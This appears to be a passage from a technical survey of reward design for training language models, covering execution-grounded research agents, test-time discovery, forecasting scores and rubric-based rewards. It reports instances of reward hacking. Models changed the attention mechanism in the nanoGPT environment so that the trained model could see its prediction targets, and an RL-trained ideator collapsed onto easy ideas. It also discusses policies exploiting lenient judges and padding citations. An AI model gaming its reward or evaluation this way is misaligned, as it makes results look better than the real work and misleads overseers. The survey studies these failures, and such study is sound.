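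Language models do not judge ideas any more reliably. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared common automatic substitutes for expert judgment, including language-model judges and measures of how much a text differs from earlier work, with 25,139 expert ratings. None matched the ratings well. The language-model judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own (7.30 versus 6.20 with one judge model, 6.67 versus 4.36 with another), a preference the expert ratings did not support.

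*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions and 68% afterwards for judgments held with strong confidence. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points, which leaves 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of these pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

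Even a judge that matched the experts perfectly would only reproduce their opinions of untested proposals, and Si, Hashimoto and Yang found that such opinions predict results poorly.

### Turning an idea into a number

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had a machine carry out the ideas instead. A language model called the ideator describes an idea in ordinary prose, and an automated executor tests it in three stages:

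1. The implementer gives the idea and an existing codebase to a coding model, which writes ten candidate sets of edits in parallel. If a set does not apply cleanly, the coding model sees the error log and can revise its edits up to twice. The implementer keeps the first set that applies.
2. The scheduler works out what hardware the experiment needs and submits the job.
3. The worker runs the experiment on graphics processors (GPUs) and uploads the measurements. If the code crashes, the run ends there.

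The team built two research environments. In the pre-training environment, the ideator has to improve nanoGPT, a program that trains a small language model (124 million parameters) from scratch. Each run lasts 25 minutes, and the reward is 1 divided by the validation loss, a measure of how badly the trained model predicts text it has not seen. In the post-training environment, the ideator has to improve a GRPO program that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The reward is the highest accuracy the model reaches on a validation set within a fixed time. In both environments, an idea whose run fails gets a reward of 0.

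Measured results can still be misleading. During early development, models several times changed the attention mechanism (the part of the network that draws on earlier text) in a way that let the model being trained see the words it was supposed to predict, which lowers the loss without improving the model. In response, the team froze the evaluation settings and made the validation step predict one token at a time.

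The reward also depends on how well the coding model implements the ideas. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own post-training ideas, 84% of them ran, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. So half of the ideas that could earn a reward with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored 0 with GPT-5, whatever their merit.

### Better averages without better ideas

The team first used the executor for evolutionary search, which adds earlier results to the ideator's prompt without changing its weights. The first batch consists of new ideas. In later batches, some prompts contain ideas that beat the baseline, with instructions to propose variants that combine their strengths. The rest contain a random sample of earlier ideas, with instructions to propose something completely different. Half the prompts are for variants at first, and this share grows over time.

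Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy in the post-training environment from the baseline's 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment reached 68.8%. Both figures are the best of many attempts on the same validation problems, so the 0.6-point difference means little, but the improvement over the baseline is far too large to explain that way. In the pre-training environment, the search cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes within the same ten rounds, but people remain far ahead, with a record of under 2.1 minutes. Of the three models that the team tried for generating ideas, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 leveled off early.

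The team then trained an ideator, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning with GRPO. Each environment has a single prompt, so the policy generated a large group of ideas at every step, 256 in the post-training environment and 128 in the pre-training environment. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in post-training and from 0.194 to 0.246 in pre-training. The best reward in each batch fluctuated without a trend.

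Even the improved average rewards are below the reward for leaving the code unchanged. The unmodified GRPO program scores 0.48, and the unmodified nanoGPT has a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. Failed runs lower the average, so a policy can raise it by proposing ideas that are easier to code. If every idea that ran had matched the nanoGPT baseline, an increase in the share of successful runs from 63% to 80% would account for the whole gain.

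The policy's proposals fit this explanation. Before the policy was trained, 51 of its 128 ideas for pre-training were versions of two simple changes: replacing one standard normalization layer with another, and averaging the model's weights over successive checkpoints. By the end of training, 119 of 128 were. The policy's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter, whereas DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew longer when it was trained on mathematics. In the first 20 rounds, the ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues therefore suspect that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which were more likely to fail.

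The reward scale makes this collapse almost inevitable. The best pre-training idea in the search had a loss of 3.1407, for a reward of 0.318, while a safe idea that matches the baseline gets 0.307. The best idea therefore has the higher expected reward only if its code runs more than 96% of the time. In post-training, where the best idea gets 0.694 and the baseline gets 0.48, the threshold is about 69%. Risky ideas would be more attractive if the reward measured improvement over the baseline and failed runs got at least as much reward as unhelpful ideas.

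The team tried three other remedies: showing the policy earlier attempts, rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing similarity between ideas. None gave clear gains in the first rounds, and the team stopped those runs early. It is hard to say how much worse reinforcement learning is than search in general, because the search used Claude and GPT-5 models, which are stronger than Qwen3-30B. The evidence for the loss of variety is clearer, because it comes from within a single training run.

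Available computing power limits how many such questions anyone can settle. Testing one pre-training idea takes eight GPUs, so testing a batch of 128 at once takes 1,024. If every run had lasted its full 25 minutes, the 68 rounds would have taken about 29,000 GPU-hours. The experiments are small by industry standards, and an idea that helps a 124-million-parameter model may not help a large one.

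### Training for the best result

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward because it produces a policy that people will use repeatedly. But a researcher who generates a hundred ideas usually needs one that works very well. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective to suit discovery. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on a single problem and keeps only the best solution, since the policy won't be used again.

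They illustrate the difficulty with a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a graphics processor. If the fastest known version takes 2,000 microseconds, one that takes 1,900 might be a breakthrough, but its reward is almost the same. Their replacement for the average is called the entropic objective. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), a follow-up, writes it in this form for a given starting point:

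$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\, \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward of an attempt, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the policy's attempts, and $\beta$ controls how much weight the best attempts get. When $\beta$ is close to 0, $J_\beta$ is close to the ordinary average. As $\beta$ grows, $J_\beta$ approaches the highest reward the policy can reach.

Suppose a cautious policy always earns 0.5, and a bold one earns 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The cautious policy has the higher average reward, 0.5 against 0.2. It also scores higher with β = 1, at 0.5 against about 0.30, but with β = 5 the bold policy scores higher, at 0.68 against 0.5.

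The update therefore gives each attempt a weight of $e^{\beta R}$ divided by the average of that quantity over the group. The attempt's advantage is this weight minus 1, leaving out a penalty for drifting from the original model. For four attempts with rewards 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, subtracting the mean gives advantages of −0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, so training doesn't push the two middling attempts in either direction. With β = 5, the entropic advantages are about −0.98, −0.72, −0.72 and 2.42, so the middling attempts become less likely almost as fast as the failure. Qwen3-30B's training lacked this pressure when the model settled on two safe ideas.

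No single β worked well across tasks. A large value made early training unstable, while a small one left almost no signal later, when improvements became tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each group so that the weights are about equally concentrated in every group, roughly as if half of the attempts shared all the weight.

Favoring the best result could make the policy converge too soon on whatever looked best early in the run. To counter this, TTT-Discover stores earlier solutions and starts new attempts from them. It prioritizes solutions that have high rewards or have led to high rewards, and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

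The team trained the open model gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps of 512 attempts each, at a cost of about $500 per problem. In one kernel competition, the model's program ran in 2,198 microseconds on an older GPU, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry, and in 1,161 microseconds on a newer one, compared with 1,371. On a past programming contest, the model scored 567,062, narrowly beating the best human score of 566,997. It also lowered the best known upper bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question in combinatorics, from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

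These problems suit the method because the measurements take little compute and are repeatable. A run needs 25,600 measurements, which would take about 85,000 GPU-hours in the nanoGPT environment. Noise would also be a problem there, because an objective that favors the highest score also favors scores that are high by chance. A kernel's author can time it again, and a program can check a mathematical construction exactly, but the result of a training run varies with its random starting values.

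### Scoring forecasts

A reward for forecasts has to work on average over many events. Favoring the best result would be a mistake, because the highest reward on any one question goes to someone who said 0% or 100% and happened to be right. The reward also has to take confidence into account. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that forecasts of 55% and 95% make the same yes-or-no prediction but express very different confidence. A reward based only on whether the prediction was correct would treat them equally.

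The usual solution is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{penalty} = (p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% costs $0.3^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. A forecast of 50% always costs 0.25. For training, the reward is the penalty with a minus sign.

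This penalty makes honesty the best strategy. If the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when $p = q$. For an event with a true probability of 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when only the true probability minimizes the average penalty.

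A forecaster can get a low penalty without skill. If one event in ten happens, someone who says 10% every time, without reading the questions, will average a penalty of 0.09. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* therefore compares each model with such a constant forecast.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with this reward. The questions came from Polymarket, where people trade contracts on future events, so a contract's price serves as a probability. Each prompt contained a question and news headlines from before the forecast date, and the model answered with a probability. A response with no readable probability received the worst possible reward, −1.

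Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. Without extra safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, it gave a probability of 0.000. The team attributes this overconfidence to GRPO dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose an event happens 90% of the time and a group contains two forecasts, 0.9 and 1.0. When the event happens, their rewards are −0.01 and 0, so the forecast of 1.0 has an advantage of 0.005. When it does not happen, the rewards are −0.81 and −1, so the advantage of 1.0 is −0.095. On average the advantage is −0.005, so training correctly discourages certainty. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the two advantages into 1 and −1. The average becomes 0.8, so training encourages certainty, because the rare large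 error now counts no more than each of the frequent small gains.

When the team left out the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. The model trained this way sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the team penalized such text in the larger runs. Another algorithm, ReMax, also avoids the division, by subtracting a baseline that a network learns to predict. ReMax's best result came from training on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 automatically generated ones, then combining seven forecasts per question. The test used 1,265 later questions. The calibration error in the table is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

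| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training clearly helped, and a small model narrowly overtook o1, a leading reasoning model of the time. Most of that lead came from the extra questions and the combined forecasts, since ReMax trained only on the Polymarket questions scored 0.199. The market remained well ahead. The gain in calibration may not require reinforcement learning, since a developer can also correct a model's probabilities afterwards with a simple formula fitted to past outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for a comparison of the two approaches with equal data and computing budgets.

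Later work also used small models. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that its 8-billion-parameter OpenForecaster did better than much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, on 449 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. OpenForecaster did worse than gpt-oss-120b.

Outcomes can also produce preference data without human comparisons. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model makes several forecasts for a question, the eventual outcome determines which forecast in each pair was closer, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. But a pair records only which forecast was closer, not by how much, so the forecast of 1.0 in the example above would win nine comparisons out of ten. The same loss of information made standard GRPO overconfident.

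### Noise and delay

A single outcome reveals very little about which of two forecasters is better, because a forecaster who gives the exact probability can still receive the larger penalty. Suppose the true probability is always 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first forecaster's penalty is 0.07 smaller when the event happens and 0.13 larger when it does not, which averages to an advantage of 0.01 per question. It takes about 340 independent questions before this average advantage is twice its standard error. Researchers can reduce the noise in an experiment's result by repeating the experiment, but they cannot repeat an event such as an election.

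*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using market prices as a reward alongside outcomes. A price of 70% is a steadier target than an outcome of 1 or 0, and it is especially useful for rare kinds of events, which supply few outcomes to learn from. The proposal keeps outcomes because a policy trained only on prices would have trouble beating the market. Prices also exist only for questions that people trade on, and some markets are more reliable than others.

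The delay before a forecast can be scored is harder to avoid. Training can use questions about past events immediately because their answers are known, but those answers can leak. A news article may carry the wrong date, or the model's original training data may cover the event. Turtel and colleagues used only headlines from before each forecast date and removed test questions whose articles revealed later information. They also trained on each question only once, in chronological order. A second pass led to severe overfitting because the model had already learned the outcomes.

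Training on events that have not happened yet removes most of these risks. FutureWorld, a system that the survey describes, lets a policy look for evidence on open questions and rewards it once the answer is known. The wait for answers limits which questions the policy can practice on. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) has a language model write questions from about 800 web sources, all with answers due within three to seven days. Such questions are plentiful and arrive quickly, but they don't directly show whether the policy can forecast events years away.

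For initial fine-tuning, the same work uses a language model to check each forecasting attempt for invented facts, mismatched dates and claims that contradict the evidence. Attempts that pass stay in the training set whether or not the forecast was correct. During reinforcement learning, a judge scores each segment of an attempt against a rubric, given only that segment and the beliefs carried over from the previous one. This gives the policy more frequent feedback than a single outcome can, but the reward again depends on a language model's judgment.

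## Rewards from written criteria scored by a language model

Developers can't test a medical answer during training by treating a patient with it, and often no later event shows whether the answer was good. But they can write a rubric of what a good answer to that question should contain, and have a judge decide which criteria each rollout meets. The reward still depends on the judge's opinion, but the judge considers several narrow questions, such as whether the answer gives the right dose, instead of one broad question about quality. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to educational testing. They call a criterion atomic if an answer can only meet it or miss it.

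### From criteria to one number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. They collected about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, mostly from existing collections with reference answers. GPT-4o turned each medical question and its reference answer into a rubric, and o3-mini did the same for science. The team instructed both models to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, each clear enough for a non-expert to apply without looking anything up. Each criterion belongs to one of four categories, each with a fixed weight.

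| Category | Content | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Facts and safety checks without which the answer is invalid | 1.0 |
| Important | Key reasoning and completeness | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful detail or style | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | A common mistake that the answer should avoid | 0.9 |

The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so the models seldom wrote many more than the minimum.

In the version called explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the share of the available weight that the answer earns:

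$$r = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_k c_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. For pitfalls, $c_j$ is 1 if the answer avoids the mistake. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind. An answer that meets the essential and pitfall criteria but misses the other two scores (1.0 + 0.9)/(1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9), or about 0.66. A verifiable reward is a special case of this formula, with a single criterion that a program can check.

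One of the team's medical rubrics shows how a summed score can hide which criteria an answer met. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis over the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but doctors should start with only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (apply the formula, recommend about 150), three important ones (explain the partial dose, show the calculation, use the patient's data), one optional one and one pitfall (ignoring the risk of overcorrection). The weights add up to 5.3.

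An answer that works through the formula correctly but recommends the full 780 earns 2.4 of the 5.3 points, or 0.45, if the judge credits the formula, the calculation and the patient's data. An answer that recommends 150 and explains why a full dose would be risky, but shows no calculation, earns 2.6 points, or 0.49. The rewards are almost equal, although the first answer recommends a dose five times too high. Under the category definitions, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but in the sum an essential criterion is worth only a little more than an important one.

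In implicit aggregation, the judge combines the criteria itself. It receives the question, the answer and the whole rubric, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues rescale to between 0 and 1. The judge can then give a dangerous dose more weight than a neat calculation. However, the reason for a low rating is harder to find, because the judge doesn't report a verdict on each criterion. This version gave the best results overall, and they describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle.

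### What a rubric adds to a judge's score

The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. For the most informative comparison, the team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All four policies in the table learned from a judge's rating of the whole answer. Their training differed in whether the judge had a rubric and whether anyone supplied a reference answer.

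| HealthBench score | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Judge with a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the top row the judge sees the reference answer, and in the bottom row only the model that writes the rubric sees it. Either aid alone adds about eight points, and together they add twelve. Much, but not all, of the benefit of rubrics therefore comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, because a rubric derived from the reference works better than the reference itself. The rubric identifies which parts of the reference matter, whereas a judge with only the reference has to work that out again for every rollout.

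Rubrics written by physicians led to a score of 34.8%, slightly less than model-written rubrics did, even though physicians also wrote the test's criteria. This difference could easily be chance, because what appears to be the same recipe scored 35.9% in one of the team's comparisons and 37.2% in another.

Most of the improvement over 23.9% remains when a model no larger than the policy writes the rubrics, which suggests that the gain does not come mainly from a strong model passing on its medical knowledge through them. When other models wrote rubrics without reference answers, the policy scored 31.9% with those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 34.2% with those from GPT-4o, so the writer's ability matters a little.

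Another objection is that the policies might simply have learned to write answers that look good against a list of criteria, since HealthBench itself uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini both assigned the training rewards and graded the main test results. The science test, GPQA-Diamond, is a useful check because it consists of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Accuracy there was up to 7% higher, in relative terms, after training with rubrics than after training on the judge's plain rating. The corresponding figure for HealthBench was 31%, so part of that larger gain may well come from the rubric format.

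All these baselines are scores from a judge, with or without a reference answer. None is a reward model trained on preference data, so the study doesn't show that rubrics are better than learning from human comparisons. Work on checklist feedback has compared the two approaches.

Criteria have to fit the question. In one run, the team used the same four criteria for every prompt: the answer is correct, complete, concise and practically useful. The resulting policy did worse than those trained with rubrics written for each question. Generic criteria leave out a prompt's specific requirements and the common mistakes in answering it. To judge whether the bicarbonate answer "contains correct information", a model must recognize without help that 780 is too much, whereas the criterion that names 150 provides that information.

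The fine details of the rubric mattered less. Training with only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Dropping the pitfalls changed nothing, and dropping the category labels gave the highest score, 38.8%. The team suggests that a model has trouble predicting which mistakes the policy will make, so the pitfalls it writes seldom apply. The choice between a weight of 0.7 and 0.3 probably deserves less attention than the wording of the criteria.

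Rubrics also make it possible to use a cheaper judge. In a separate comparison on medical prompts, the policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without, and the one trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 27.9% and 25.3%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, rubrics added almost nothing (25.0% against 24.9%), so the benefit did not grow steadily as judges got smaller.

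### Other ways to combine the verdicts

Most later work keeps some form of the weighted sum. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form as the sum of each criterion's score multiplied by its weight. Some versions allow partial credit. Others give harmful content a negative weight and divide the total by the sum of the positive weights only, so a bad enough answer scores below zero.

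A developer can make the essential criteria a condition for receiving any reward, so that good calculations can't make up for a dangerous dose. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. The reward becomes 0 if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. The remaining criteria count only once the answer has passed.

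On the bicarbonate question, this rule would give the dangerous answer 0. It would also give 0 to the safe answer, which never shows the formula, because the rubric marks the formula as essential too. If every answer in a group misses at least one essential criterion, they all score 0 and the model can't learn from comparing them. Deciding which criteria are essential therefore takes more care with a strict condition than with a weighted sum.

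The same work also reduces how much the judge has to decide. If a criterion concerns something definite, such as a time, a number or the position of an object, a language model only extracts the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model is not given the correct value, because it might copy that instead of reading what the policy wrote. For criteria that need interpretation, the judge receives the text but not the image, so that it can't work out the answer itself and credit the policy with it. On three sets of training data, the method raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2, compared with training on a single check of the final answer. The gains are modest, as expected on tasks where a program can already check the final answer.

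Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to fixed points for another reason. The points state how important a criterion is, but not how well it separates the policy's current answers. Also, two answers that meet quite different criteria can end up with the same total. Their alternative comes from the statistics of school examinations, where a question that strong students usually get right and weak students usually get wrong reveals more than one that both groups guess at. In the standard form of such a model, the probability that an answer of quality $\theta$ meets criterion $j$ is

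$$P(c_j = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

where $b_j$ is how hard the criterion is and $a_j$ how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The reward is the estimated $\theta$. The formula resembles Bradley–Terry, with the criterion in the place of the opposing answer. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO, averaged over four sets of medical, scientific and general tasks.

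The model assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, so that better answers are more likely to meet each of them. The bicarbonate rubric may violate this assumption, because an answer can be thorough without being safe. If thoroughness accounts for most of the pattern in the verdicts, the model will treat a criterion about the dose as a poor indicator of quality and give it little weight.

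### Experts, documents and the web as sources of criteria

A reference answer is a convenient source of criteria, but many tasks don't have one. Experts can write the rubrics instead, as the physicians did for HealthBench, although their time is expensive. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, spend it once. Their policy rewrites a user's question so that a search engine will find the right documents. The procedure, developed at the investment company Vanguard, has four steps:

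1. Experts grade about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2 and explain their grades.
2. The team condenses the explanations into four criteria: the rewrite keeps the user's intent, keeps names and numbers, is specific, and is well formed.
3. The team compares a judge's scores under these criteria with expert grades it has set aside.
4. If the scores agree, the judge applies the criteria throughout training, and the reward blends its score with a measure of whether the search found the answer.

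With a pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of the groups contained any difference in reward, compared with 44% with the blended reward. Measures of how often and how high the right document appeared among the top three results improved by up to 6.7%. Some of these gains must come from the search measure, which also gives partial credit, so it is unclear how much the experts contributed. The training questions came from Natural Questions, a public collection of general-knowledge queries, so the result is weak evidence about specialized financial documents.

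This method uses the same criteria for every question, which worked badly in medicine. They may be adequate here because rewriting a search query is a narrow task, and the same few faults recur whatever the subject.

When questions need specific facts, the criteria can come from documents instead of an expert. In *QuRL*, Wei, Zong and colleagues (2026) automatically extract criteria for each question from online sources, covering both facts and writing quality. They report a total gain of 17.0 points on their evaluation benchmark. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, starts from the documents. A language model summarizes each of roughly 100,000 scientific and technical reports, then writes questions about it and rubrics for them. The questions and rubrics have to make sense without the report. The judge sees supporting material that the policy never sees, which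 makes checking an answer easier than producing it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way also improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to the reports.

A developer could also use documents to continue the model's original training in next-token prediction. *ARES* (2026), which likewise turns documents into questions with rubrics, compares this approach with reinforcement learning using the rubrics. Reinforcement learning led to scores 6.41 points higher on HealthBench and 15.49 points higher on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. The difference was modest on tests of knowledge. This makes sense if rubrics mainly teach a model how to use what it knows in an answer.

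In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) measured how much outside information improves the criteria. They trained a policy that writes long research reports with web searches and citations, using each of three kinds of criteria for 500 steps, and averaged its scores over four benchmarks. A single general instruction for all questions barely changed the average, which was 54.8 against 54.7 before training. It improved one benchmark by seven points and made the other three worse. Rubrics that a language model wrote for each question from memory gave 55.6, and rubrics it wrote after searching the web gave 56.7. Rubrics written from memory cannot include recent findings or facts the model doesn't know, so the judge will not look for them.

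### Changing the question as well as the rubric

Some questions are too broad for any good rubric. A useful answer to "explain machine learning" could cover hundreds of things, so the criteria either leave out most of them or become vague. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewrites the question first. One of the paper's examples shows that simply telling a model to make the question more specific can ruin the reward.

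The original question was what testosterone level is safe for men. The simple rewrite was a request for the upper limit in a 2018 Endocrine Society guideline, and the criteria required a particular figure from it. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so the policy could learn nothing from them. The team found the same pattern in other cases where the rewriting model had invented a document or cited one that nobody could consult. In such cases, the rubric tends to reward a refusal, but the policy keeps attempting a helpful answer.

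QUBRIC instead first collects answers from four strong models and breaks them into key points. The rewriting model then picks one or two points and writes a scenario from which a reader can work them out. In the example, a sports doctor reviews the results of an Olympic powerlifter whose morning testosterone is 1,450 nanograms per deciliter. The criteria include ruling out natural causes and considering testosterone from outside the body. Ten of the 13 criteria now distinguished between the four answers.

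A model writes the criteria by comparing a strong model's answer with the policy's and looking for content that the policy left out. A final filter keeps only the questions that the policy passes between 20% and 50% of the time. The reward weights the question-specific criteria at 0.7 and general criteria on safety, factual accuracy and formatting at 0.3.

The team tested each part by removing it. The benchmark is ArenaHard, in which a judge compares answers to difficult user prompts.

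| Training | ArenaHard score, hard prompts |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.0 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 68.6 |
| Questions reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 |
| Questions narrowed without key points | 73.6 |
| Criteria written without the policy's answers | 71.1 |
| No filter for difficulty | 69.7 |
| Full method | 76.5 |

Training with rubrics for the original questions made the policy worse than no reinforcement learning. These questions came from ordinary conversations with chatbots, while the medical questions mostly had a definite answer, which may explain why the results in medicine seem to conflict with this one. The full method also raised the score on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories with exact answers, from 64.5 to 68.8, although this was a single run. The score on IFEval, which tests exact instruction-following, fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

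The method avoids part of the original problem, because a question with one or two correct key points is no longer very open-ended. Rewriting a question can also change its context, as the original question about a safe testosterone level probably did not come from an Olympic doctor. The policy is trained on questions that a judge can grade, in the hope that it will also improve on those that a judge cannot. Results on ArenaHard give some support for this, since its prompts are not rewritten to suit a rubric.

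Zhang and colleagues also explain why the wording of criteria matters. They call a criterion constitutive if it contains the knowledge needed to apply it, such as "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". A presupposing criterion, such as one that requires a scientifically accurate explanation, relies on the judge to have that knowledge. Four judge models agreed more closely with a fifth on constitutive criteria, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.72 against 0.61 on presupposing ones (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though the sample included only 59 presupposing criteria.

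Even with precise criteria, some judges are mostly too lenient and others mostly too strict. On 100 verdicts that people also checked, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 answers and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 13. Leniency changes the policy only if it favors some answers in a group over others, and the policy can then learn to produce the kind of answers it favors.

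### Criteria that change during training

A rubric written before training describes how good and bad answers differ at that time. If the policy learns to meet eight of ten criteria every time, only the other two still provide a training signal.

Shao and colleagues keep the rubric useful by adding to it at every step:

1. The policy writes several reports on the same question, using its own searches.
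2. A language model reads the reports, the search results and the current rubric, and proposes new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths or facts that the rubric doesn't yet mention. Negative ones describe bad habits, such as copying long passages from sources to make the citations look accurate.
3. A judge scores the reports, and the scores update the policy.
4. The system drops any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same, and keeps a fixed number of those with the widest spread.

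The system keeps the original criteria from the web search throughout. This precaution is sensible because a criterion that every report meets may be a safety requirement. If the system deleted that criterion, the policy could later stop meeting it without losing any reward.

Training with the changing rubrics produced scores up to two points higher than training with the original ones alone, averaged over three benchmarks, and the difference grew as training went on. After the complete training, which included fine-tuning on examples from GPT-5, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial system of the time. The lead came entirely from a benchmark on scientific literature, where citations count toward the score, and OpenAI's system was slightly ahead on the other three. The method did not depend on a strong judge,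 since replacing the GPT-4.1 models with the 8-billion-parameter model that training started from lowered the score by only 1.3 points.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer as well as the policy. At each step, the policy produces several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics. A rubric's reward depends partly on the standard deviation of the scores that answers receive under it, so the rubric writer has to keep finding differences between the policy's answers.

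A rubric can separate answers without measuring anything worthwhile. For example, if a criterion requires an even number of sentences and two of four answers meet it, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible. EvoRubrics therefore also rewards a rubric for covering varied topics, resembling a rubric that people trust, and being helpful. To measure helpfulness, EvoRubrics has the policy revise its answers according to the new rubric and the judge check whether they have improved under the trusted one. Adding a sentence to make the count even wouldn't improve an answer under the trusted rubric.

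In a variant without a trusted rubric, the judge measures improvement under the new rubric. The criterion about sentences would then score very well, because it is easy to satisfy. Ding and colleagues still report meaningful gains from this variant, and they report better results from the full method than from fixed rubrics or earlier methods that change the rubric. For most tasks the trusted rubric seems worth including, because without it nothing connects the criteria to what people want.

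Other work deals with narrower problems. If the number of criteria changes during training, a reward of 0.7 no longer means the same thing. *RARE* (2026) replaces only the criteria that have stopped distinguishing between answers, and gives each replacement the same maximum score as the old one. The judge then rescores the same answers before the policy changes. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why all the answers in a group might get equal rewards. If the answers differ, the rubric doesn't capture the difference, and the method uses the case to train the rubric writer. If the answers are nearly identical, a better rubric wouldn't help, so the method leaves the group out of the policy's update.

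All of these methods make progress harder to track. When the criteria become stricter, the average reward can fall while the policy improves, and it can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality. Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training did not necessarily mean better benchmark results, so developers need a separate, fixed test.

### Scoring by the probability of a reference answer

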